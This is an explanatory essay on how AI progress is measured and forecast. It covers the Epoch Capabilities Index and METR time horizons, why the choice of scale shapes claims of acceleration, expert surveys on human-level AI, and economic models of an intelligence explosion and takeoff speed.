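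Actual scores roughly fit this. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the ECI rose 29 points, from 126 to 155. The time horizon rose from about four minutes to about 12 hours, which is seven and a half doublings, or just under four ECI points per doubling. If the ECI rose 14 points a year, the horizon would double every three to four months, close to METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months.

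Individual steps still look very different on the two scales. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose from about five hours to about 12. Measured in hours, that is a bigger advance than all of AI's progress up to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the same step is five points, about a fifth of the rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

Hours are a familiar unit, but equal steps in the logarithm of human time are not always equal steps in difficulty for an AI. METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with that logarithm. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve fitted to the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. The curve is close to straight for most lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for an AI than 3-minute tasks. Their model predicted held-out results better than their METR-based comparison model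 did on all 12 measures they tried.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into time. After they rescaled these estimates to match METR's chart, the points were almost identical to METR's time horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of time. METR's set included no tasks longer than 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the relationship between human time and difficulty stays linear beyond that length.

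### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI used the ECI and three other measures to test whether progress had sped up. It compared eight curves. The first was a straight line, and the second was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The third was a line that could bend once, at a date chosen by software. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic speed-up, through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential, to a hyperbola. Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so even a straight line on that measure means exponential growth.

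Epoch AI judged the curves by hindcasting. It fitted each curve to an early part of the data and measured its errors on later models, mainly those from the next six months. It then added one more observation, refitted the curve and measured the errors again, repeating this process through the data.

| Measure | First forecasts made with data up to | Evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Strong |
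| METR's 50% time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Strong |
| An index of several maths benchmarks | September 2024 | Strong |
| An index based on WeirdML | January 2025 | None |

On the first three measures, the pair of lines did best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On the WeirdML index, a single straight line did best.

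The test is better evidence that progress sped up than evidence of how it sped up. On each of the first three measures, several other accelerating curves also forecast well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. A pair of lines implies a trend break in late 2024, while a quadratic implies a gradual acceleration. Epoch AI had acknowledged in earlier work that looking for a single breakpoint could miss a more gradual speed-up. The pair of lines also relies on hindsight, because nobody in early 2024 could have drawn a line for reasoning models that didn't exist yet.

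Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML showed no acceleration because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and maths, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on tasks without checkable answers may not have sped up as much. But the WeirdML index includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

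### Why test results can't fix the spacing

All these results assume that the axis is an interval scale, meaning that equal distances on it represent equal amounts of progress. Calendar years form an interval scale, because the gap from 1900 to 1950 is as long as the gap from 1950 to 2000. Length and money are ratio scales, which also have a true zero. Doubling and percentage growth only make sense on a ratio scale. Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives only the order.

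The ECI is clearly not a ratio scale. Epoch AI describes its scale as arbitrary, and a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than 130. Critics go further and argue that AI capability has no interval scale either. In the case of the ECI, the spacing comes from the logistic formula, and a different formula can give different spacing with exactly the same predictions. To see this, define new numbers for capability and difficulty:

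U = 2^(C/4) and V = 2^(D/4)

The expected score then becomes

p = U^a / (U^a + V^a), where a = 4α / ln 2

Using U instead of C gives the same predicted score for every model on every benchmark, so no test result could favour one over the other. But when C rises steadily by 14 points a year, U doubles every 3.4 months. Whether AI capability is growing linearly or exponentially therefore depends on which of the two we call "capability".

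*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, assumes that a model's accuracy rises roughly in proportion to its capability, except on benchmarks that are far too easy or too hard for it. Ho, Denain and colleagues considered this the simplest option, and it is a reasonable convention. Replacing the logistic curve with another common S-curve would probably change the details more than the overall trend. But the assumption has to be made for every benchmark, and the scores don't show that going from 40% to 50% takes the same amount of progress on each.

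Rescaling can also create or remove an inflection point. On Epoch AI's trend line, the ECI of the best models passed 145.4 in April 2025. Their expected score on ARC-AGI was then 50%, where a logistic curve rises fastest, so anyone who tracked only ARC-AGI would have found an inflection point that month. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160, the inflection point would have come a year later, and on the ECI itself there is no inflection point.

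In the extreme case, one could label each level of capability with the date when the best model first reached it. Progress would then always have been one year per year, with no acceleration in 2024 or at any other time. This scale is useless for forecasting, but it preserves the order of the best models, so rejecting it takes an argument about what capability means.

The choice of benchmarks may matter more than the choice of formula. Designers write new benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their time, and many of those that appeared from 2024 onward involve maths, coding or long chains of reasoning. If these benchmarks especially suit reasoning models, the index would show faster progress partly because its benchmarks had changed. METR's tasks also come from several sets, and the kind of task varies with length, so similar breaks in the ECI and in time horizons may not be independent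 evidence.

Lee's figures show how much the mix of tests can matter. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on a version of the ECI for maths, the highest at the time, but 164 on a version for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so its steady line fits the theory that changing tests caused the apparent acceleration, but it fits Epoch AI's explanation about training equally well.

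### Felten's search for a natural measure

If test results can't determine the scale, perhaps one scale is more natural than the others. The computer scientist Edward Felten argued this about chess in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post on a Princeton University blog. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% of the points. Felten's previous post showed that the ratings of the best programs rose in close to a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the quality of algorithms improved exponentially. He concluded that exponential growth in an AI system's inputs may produce only linear growth in its performance.

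Some readers answered that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Felten agreed that exponentiating every rating gives an equivalent scale, which he called ExpElo. Elo predicts a result from the difference between two players' ratings and ExpElo from their ratio, but the predictions are identical. At the historical rate of 50 Elo points a year, a program's odds against a fixed opponent double about every 2.4 years, so a chart of ExpElo would show exponential growth.

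Felten still preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the U.S. Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced at 200 points each. These reasons show that Elo is convenient for comparing people, but they are weaker evidence that 200 points represent the same amount of skill at every level, or that the scale suits machines far stronger than any person. A commenter objected that only the order of players is real. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess, but he thought many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

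Error rates are better defined than capability, but plotting them requires the same choice of scale. A fall from 10% to 1% and a fall from 1% to 0.1% are both tenfold improvements, but the first prevents ten times as many mistakes. Whether the ratio or the number of mistakes prevented matters more depends on what the system is for.

The same problem affects claims about growth rates. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano replied in a comment that population had once grown by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. Evidence can settle that disagreement, at least in principle, because population has a true zero and people can be counted. Nobody can measure the percentage growth rate of machine intelligence without first choosing a zero.

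In Felten's chess example, Elo and ExpElo both have a ceiling that no rescaling can remove, because no player can do better than perfect play.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers had a similar dispute over whether larger language models suddenly gain new abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance but models above a certain size did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Marking a whole answer right or wrong hides progress on its parts. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the same family of models improved smoothly with size.

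For example, when a task has many steps that must all be right and errors are independent, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost zero |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

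Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% per step lifts success on the 50-step task from 0.5% to 61%. If the error rate per step, ε, halves at regular intervals, success on n steps is roughly e^(−nε), which is a Gompertz curve in time with its inflection point at 37%. The inflection comes when ε equals 1/n, which is 2% for 50 steps and 0.2% for 500 steps, so the longer task reaches it 3.3 halvings later. The error rate itself falls exponentially, with no inflection point.

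Both measures are valid. Someone who needs all 50 steps of a task done correctly gets little value from 90% accuracy per step and a lot from 99%, so the jump in usefulness is real. But the jump happens at different times for tasks of different lengths, and someone who tracks the error rate can anticipate it.

Later research suggests the metric doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the metric gave partial credit.

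Stretching the vertical axis can't explain such a result, because a truly flat section of a curve stays flat on every scale that preserves order. But the section might only look flat because the test has too few problems to detect a slow rise. A model with a 0.5% success rate has about a 60% chance of failing all of 100 problems. Even smooth improvement can be hard to forecast from test scores. In a 2024 follow-up paper, Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores on multiple-choice tests depend on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong answers listed, which is hard to predict from the model's size.

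### Claims that survive any choice of scale

Some claims about AI progress don't depend on how the vertical axis is spaced. The table shows whether each of five claims still holds under a change of zero and unit, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and under every rescaling that preserves order.

| Claim | New zero and unit | Any order-preserving rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra | Still true | Still true |
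| Models without reasoning took over five months to match o1-mini | Still true | Still true |
| Progress sped up in 2024 | Still true | Can become false |
| Progress has passed an inflection point | Still true | Can become false |
| Capability doubles every few months | Can become false | Can become false |

The second claim uses Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6 on the ECI in September 2024, and no model without reasoning exceeded that until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A lag in months is the same on the ECI, on U or on any other scale that ranks the models in the same order. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about four months behind the best models in July 2026, because GPT-5.4 Pro had passed its score in March. Given the uncertainty in Kimi K3's own score, the lag could be between three and seven months.

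Comparing rates of improvement is safer when two groups of models have the same score, because a smooth rescaling then changes both rates by the same factor. The leading reasoning and non-reasoning models overlap only at scores around 137. The slower non-reasoning trend is based almost entirely on scores below that level, and the faster reasoning trend on scores above it. The early lead of reasoning models is therefore better supported than the claim that they improve more than twice as fast.

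Dates in the past also don't depend on the choice of vertical scale, but forecasts can. Success on the 50-step task passes 50% on the same day that accuracy per step passes 98.6%, whichever of the two a chart shows. A forecaster who simply extends whatever looks like a straight line may predict a different day from each chart. People can still check a forecast without agreeing on a scale.

Even rankings depend on which benchmarks go into the index, as GPT-6 Astra's scores for maths and software show. Measures of real-world results avoid part of this problem because they have their own units, such as money, hours of work or the number of security breaches. They can also use a fixed standard that people care about. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI,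 met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. The date when a model first meets that standard will not depend on the choice of scale, but the ECI score it will need is unknown.

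## Expert surveys and the wording of milestones

Some forecasters ask people when they expect AI to reach a milestone instead of fitting a curve. The dates they collect still depend on how the question describes the milestone. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, two descriptions of what looks like the same milestone produced dates almost 70 years apart.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading venues, and 2,778 people (15% of those contacted) took part.

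They asked 1,714 of these researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They asked 774 others about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases, they told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

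Each researcher gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average curve reached 50% in each round. For the first round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) puts the occupations date 122 years away.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
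| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to take over every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, a year that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the tasks date moved by 13 years, but asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the date by five times as much.

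The survey software assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from optimists getting one question and pessimists the other. But the two questions differed in more than one way, and Grace and colleagues don't know which difference mattered. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

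The jobs that people named are weak evidence against the explanation about physical work, because the most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts. It seems more likely that people gave late dates because they had just thought of the hardest job to automate, though only a survey that varied one feature at a time could confirm this.

A second difference in wording moved the dates. Half the researchers gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answers before any curve fitting.

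| What researchers had to estimate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

In questions about tasks, respondents who were given a probability and asked for a number of years put a 50% chance at 20 years, while those who were given a number of years and asked for a probability put it at 40. Nobody knows which format is more accurate. AI Impacts tests its wording by having trial respondents think aloud. According to its *FAQ*, it keeps all the versions of its questions because the answers have proved sensitive to which version is used.

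Adamczewski found that other writers had reported the tasks date, 2047, far more often than the occupations date. He prefers to pool the two questions, which gives a median of 2073, and to report a range of 2048 to 2103. Pooling stops people from picking whichever date suits them, but 2073 is a compromise between two contradictory answers. He also found that respondents' probabilities on the occupations question for 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The two groups may disagree about AI, or they may have understood the question differently.

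### Newer definitions of human-level AI

The abbreviation HLMI refers to more than one milestone. AI Impacts uses it for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses it for human-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

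The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), this meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It could cost up to five times as much as a person. (A footnote to the same post describes a different standard, the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

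The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it happens before 2100. Both groups gave an 80% chance of that. Without this assumption, someone with the experts' median views would give a 50% chance by about 2057, because 50% is 80% of 62.5%, and 2057 is about halfway between the experts' 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065.

In most respects this milestone is much easier than the one from 2023. It leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of tasks and permits a higher cost. LEAP's experts also answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress, yet their date is three years later. LEAP's standard is stricter in that it requires a product on the market and compares it with very good professionals. Its panel also includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. The two dates therefore don't show whether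 expert opinion has become more or less optimistic. It is better to compare survey rounds that ask similar people the same questions. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the view of the researchers surveyed in 2024 as "sooner than we thought".

LEAP's date of 2050 also differs from Lifland and colleagues' date partly because the milestones are defined differently. Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but that milestone covers one kind of work at one company, while LEAP's covers every desk job. Even so, a 23-year gap implies that the LEAP panel either expects much slower progress in AI research or doubts that such progress would spread quickly to other work.

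LEAP's AGI question also requires more than half of the panel to agree that AGI exists. Forecasts of a panel's future opinion are easy to misread. An earlier LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who was certain that 23 out of 100 panelists would choose "rapid" would also answer 23%, while seeing no chance that a majority would choose it. After critics objected, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

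Answers within one group can differ widely depending on the milestone. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey by Anthropic, found that 39% of American adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures are 91% and just over half. These beliefs are consistent, because an AI could produce one brilliant result without being competent at everything in an ordinary job. But a newspaper could report that much of the public expects superhuman AI within four years, or that hardly anyone does, depending on which question it used.

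### A date that receded while AI improved

Forecasting platforms try to avoid vague definitions by listing specific tests. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked users of the platform Metaculus to predict when a single system would first be able to pass several such tests. One is a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot competition. Another requires a score at the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from a system with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.

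The Metaculus median forecast moved later during 2025, even though AI was improving quickly. It was 2026 in February, 7 February 2027 in June, 16 April 2027 in September and 17 October 2027 in late October. Between June and late October, a period of less than five months, the median moved eight months later. By contrast, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five groups of forecasters it looked at had shortened their estimates in recent years.

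The SAT condition may be part of the reason. Developers train large models on much of the public web, which contains far more than ten SAT exams, so a model could master school mathematics and still not qualify. Some of the movement is also automatic, since each month without a qualifying system rules out the earliest dates and pushes the median back. The four medians alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

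A stricter Metaculus question about general AI has looser rules for deciding when a system has passed. According to the copy of the rules on Manifold, another forecasting site, a system can qualify if it demonstrates every ability on the list, if its developers credibly state that it could, or if the question's author and two AI experts decide so by majority vote. Someone's judgement could therefore settle the date without a complete test. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny play-money market, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not call the system that qualified AGI.

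### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

Nobody can yet say who was right about AGI, but many shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer and member of the LEAP panel, reviewed 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off, and that AI experts had done better but had still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

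| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above each group's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
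| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers in late 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row is the largest miss, as Todd had given it only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Experts on the LEAP panel had also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

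Todd's timing makes forecasters look somewhat more cautious than they were, because by October a forecast for the end of December can already have proved too low but not yet too high. Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may turn out to be an overestimate. The forecast for work tasks was for the end of 2025, so it doesn't have this problem, and it was also too low. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

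Some forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, respondents to another survey predicted a FrontierMath score of 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They predicted 60% on OSWorld, which tests computer use, and the result was 72.6%. Their forecast for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench was about 20 points too low.

Superforecasters may also no longer be the most cautious group. In spring 2026, LEAP respondents forecast when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among members of the public.

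### Straight lines, slow growth rates and unclear milestones

People in experiments often underestimate exponential growth by assuming that it is linear, and Todd admits to a version of this mistake. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He also gives a second reason, which concerns the rate of growth rather than its shape. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

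Todd's FrontierMath forecasts suggest that the growth rate mattered more than the shape of the curve. He expected scores of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. In odds, which suit scores that can't exceed 100%, his forecast doubles about every eight months. The actual scores rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, and the odds doubled about every two months. Someone who had the curve's shape exactly right but used Todd's rate would still have been years too late.

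The LEAP forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon are harder to interpret. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours, up from 15 minutes in March 2025. A straight line through those two points gives 2.3 hours for the end of 2026, and an exponential gives nearly five. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, which fits an exponential that doubles every seven months, METR's old long-run rate. The same median could also come from a panel in which some experts assumed linear growth and others assumed steep curves. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

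Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 specific milestones with what had happened six years later and judged them "just right". Straight-line thinking should have made these older forecasts too slow as well. The difference could arise if forecasters had roughly the right pace until progress sped up around 2024, or if their errors on different milestones happened to cancel out.

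Disputed definitions explain very little of the error in forecasts of revenue and benchmark scores, because everyone can check the same number. They matter much more for AGI, where even people who forecast benchmarks perfectly would still disagree widely about when it will arrive. In the survey of 2025 benchmarks, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away, have this kind of disagreement. A crucial part of it is how well a high benchmark score reflects an AI's ability to do real work.

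## The intelligence explosion as a threshold in feedback

Most milestones in expert surveys are levels that somebody chose, and a different choice gives a different date. The theory of an intelligence explosion has a threshold that does not depend on such a choice. Once AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, progress will keep speeding up by itself only if the improvement from each round of research exceeds a certain value. Researchers disagree about whether AI is above or below that value.

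### Good's ultraintelligent machine and Vinge's singularity

The idea goes back to a 1965 article by the British statistician I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

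The threshold in Good's argument is the point when machines become better than people at designing machines. Until then, progress depends on human designers, whose abilities hardly change from one decade to the next. After that, machines do the designing, and as they improve, so does their ability to design better machines.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described this step as the start of a "singularity" in a 1993 paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that animals adapt by natural selection, which takes many generations, while people can imagine the result of an action before trying it and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected a similar jump in speed once minds greater than ours drove progress, partly because they would create still greater minds in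 ever less time.

Neither argument establishes an explosion, because a machine that can improve on its own design may be able to improve it only slightly. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better than itself, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is better than its designer, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion also requires designers to get better at least as fast as the problems get harder.

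### When software does the research

A simple model from the economics of ideas makes this condition exact. Let R be all the AI research done so far, and let S be the quality of AI software, such as how much it can do with a given amount of computing power. Then

S = R^r

The exponent r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that software twice as good does research twice as fast. In suitable units, the speed of research is

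R′ = S = R^r

Dividing by R gives the percentage growth rate, R^(r−1). If r is above 1, this rate rises as research accumulates, and growth is hyperbolic. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero, but the software keeps improving.

Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

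| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First 2 doublings | First 10 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 13.1 months | 148 months | Never |
| 1 | The same | 12 months | 60 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 11.3 months | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 10.8 months | 26 months | 29 months |

*AI 2027* uses the rule that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. This corresponds to an r of about 1.18 if a doubling of the time horizon counts as a doubling of software quality.

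After two doublings, the curves for r = 0.8 and r = 1.2 are less than two months apart, so they would be hard to distinguish on a chart. The curve for r = 1.2 also has no point at which the explosion begins. Determining whether AI has crossed the threshold therefore requires estimating r.

In reality r would probably change. As software approaches the best that is possible, each further doubling should take more research, so r should fall. The growth rate of R is S/R, which rises while r is above 1 and falls once r is below 1. So if r starts above 1 and later drops below it, cumulative research has an inflection point on a logarithmic axis exactly when r passes 1. This is when the growth rate peaks, well after the explosion has started.

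### Human work and experiments

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research. If AI instead does a share f of the work, a fixed number of people do the rest. Economists often combine inputs with the Cobb-Douglas formula, which raises each input to the power of its share and multiplies the results. The speed of research is then proportional to S^f, and growth accelerates by itself only if r × f is above 1. With an r of 1.2, AI would have to do more than 83% of the work, so a company could automate half its research and get much faster but still be below the threshold.

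Experiments impose a similar limit, because researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses a rule of thumb in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If computing power is fixed, even fully automating the labour gives R′ = R^(0.55r), so r has to exceed 1.8.

Better algorithms might loosen this limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software quality also doubled the number of experiments that a chip could run, software would multiply both inputs and the threshold would return to 1. But this works less well for ideas that researchers can only test on very large models.

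In the Cobb-Douglas formula, more of one input can always make up for less of another. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026), in a note on research at Anthropic, compares other inputs to left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other. If coding is half of a researcher's work and the other half is a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast coding only doubles output.

Kwa argues that coding and the rest of research are not linked this rigidly. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the link were rigid and they had previously spent half their time coding, their code output could at most have doubled. A somewhat looser link would fit the figures only if AI made coding 23 times as fast and researchers now spent 17% of their time on it. Kwa doubts that the link is even that tight. Code output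 does not show whether plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing power.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast cumulative research has grown. If both grew exponentially, r is the ratio of their growth rates. Suppose software efficiency tripled each year while cumulative research grew 2.5-fold. Then r is ln 3 / ln 2.5, or 1.2. If research grew fourfold instead, r is 0.8. A fairly modest error in counting research effort can therefore change the forecast from an explosion (r above 1) to a slowdown (r below 1).

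In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho published estimates for several kinds of software. The chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records, gave an r of about 0.8. Some other kinds of software gave values above 1, with wide margins of error. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, were more inclined to think r is above 1. In 2025, they used a central estimate of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and 39% less time at the top.

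The two sides disagree about what the historical data leave out. Erdil and Besiroglu emphasise that past researchers also had more computing power every year, so crediting all the progress to their labour makes r too high for a future in which labour grows much faster than the supply of chips. Davidson and colleagues point out that efficiency figures measure only reductions in the computing power software needs to do the same thing. The figures miss improvements that let software do something new, which makes r too low.

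In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, using data from four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, the two were good substitutes, which makes an explosion more likely. In another, which allowed for the growing size of the leading models, they were complements, so a shortage of chips would hold research back. Four companies were too few to determine which version was right.

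### From gradual automation to the length of a takeoff

Real companies would automate research gradually while continuing to buy chips. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy models this process. It defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

Davidson's model measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computing power used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. More effective compute allows AI to automate more tasks. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* explain that this automation feeds back into AI progress by raising the economic value of AI, which attracts investment, and by speeding up research on chips and algorithms. The length of the takeoff depends on how much more effective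 compute is needed to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100%, and on how fast effective compute grows along the way.

Suppose automating the last tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating the first 20%, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Without feedback, takeoff lasts four years. If automation speeds up growth to 1.5 times its original rate during the second tenfold increase, twice during the third and four times during the fourth, the four increases take 12, 8, 6 and 3 months, so takeoff lasts 29 months.

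This example doesn't require r to be above 1. Takeoff covers a finite distance, so it can be short even when feedback is too weak to sustain itself, and it can still take many years with r above 1 if the distance is long. Davidson gave roughly a 50% chance that takeoff would last less than three years, and about a 25% chance that it would last less than one year.

Gradual takeoffs also bring some effects earlier. The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares a "slow" takeoff with a "fast" one, in which AI stays far below human level until a single insight brings it to that level. AI is more capable at every date in the slow version because it has been improving all along.

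The length of a takeoff also depends on the endpoints chosen. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) argues that the usual ones, AGI and superintelligence, are too vague. She prefers to ask how much progress physical technologies such as batteries and robots make in each calendar year, measured in years of progress at the old human pace. By that measure, someone who expects AI to automate all research at a software company soon could still expect very little acceleration.

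### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until 2026, the debate about feedback relied mostly on historical data and theory. In November of that year, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

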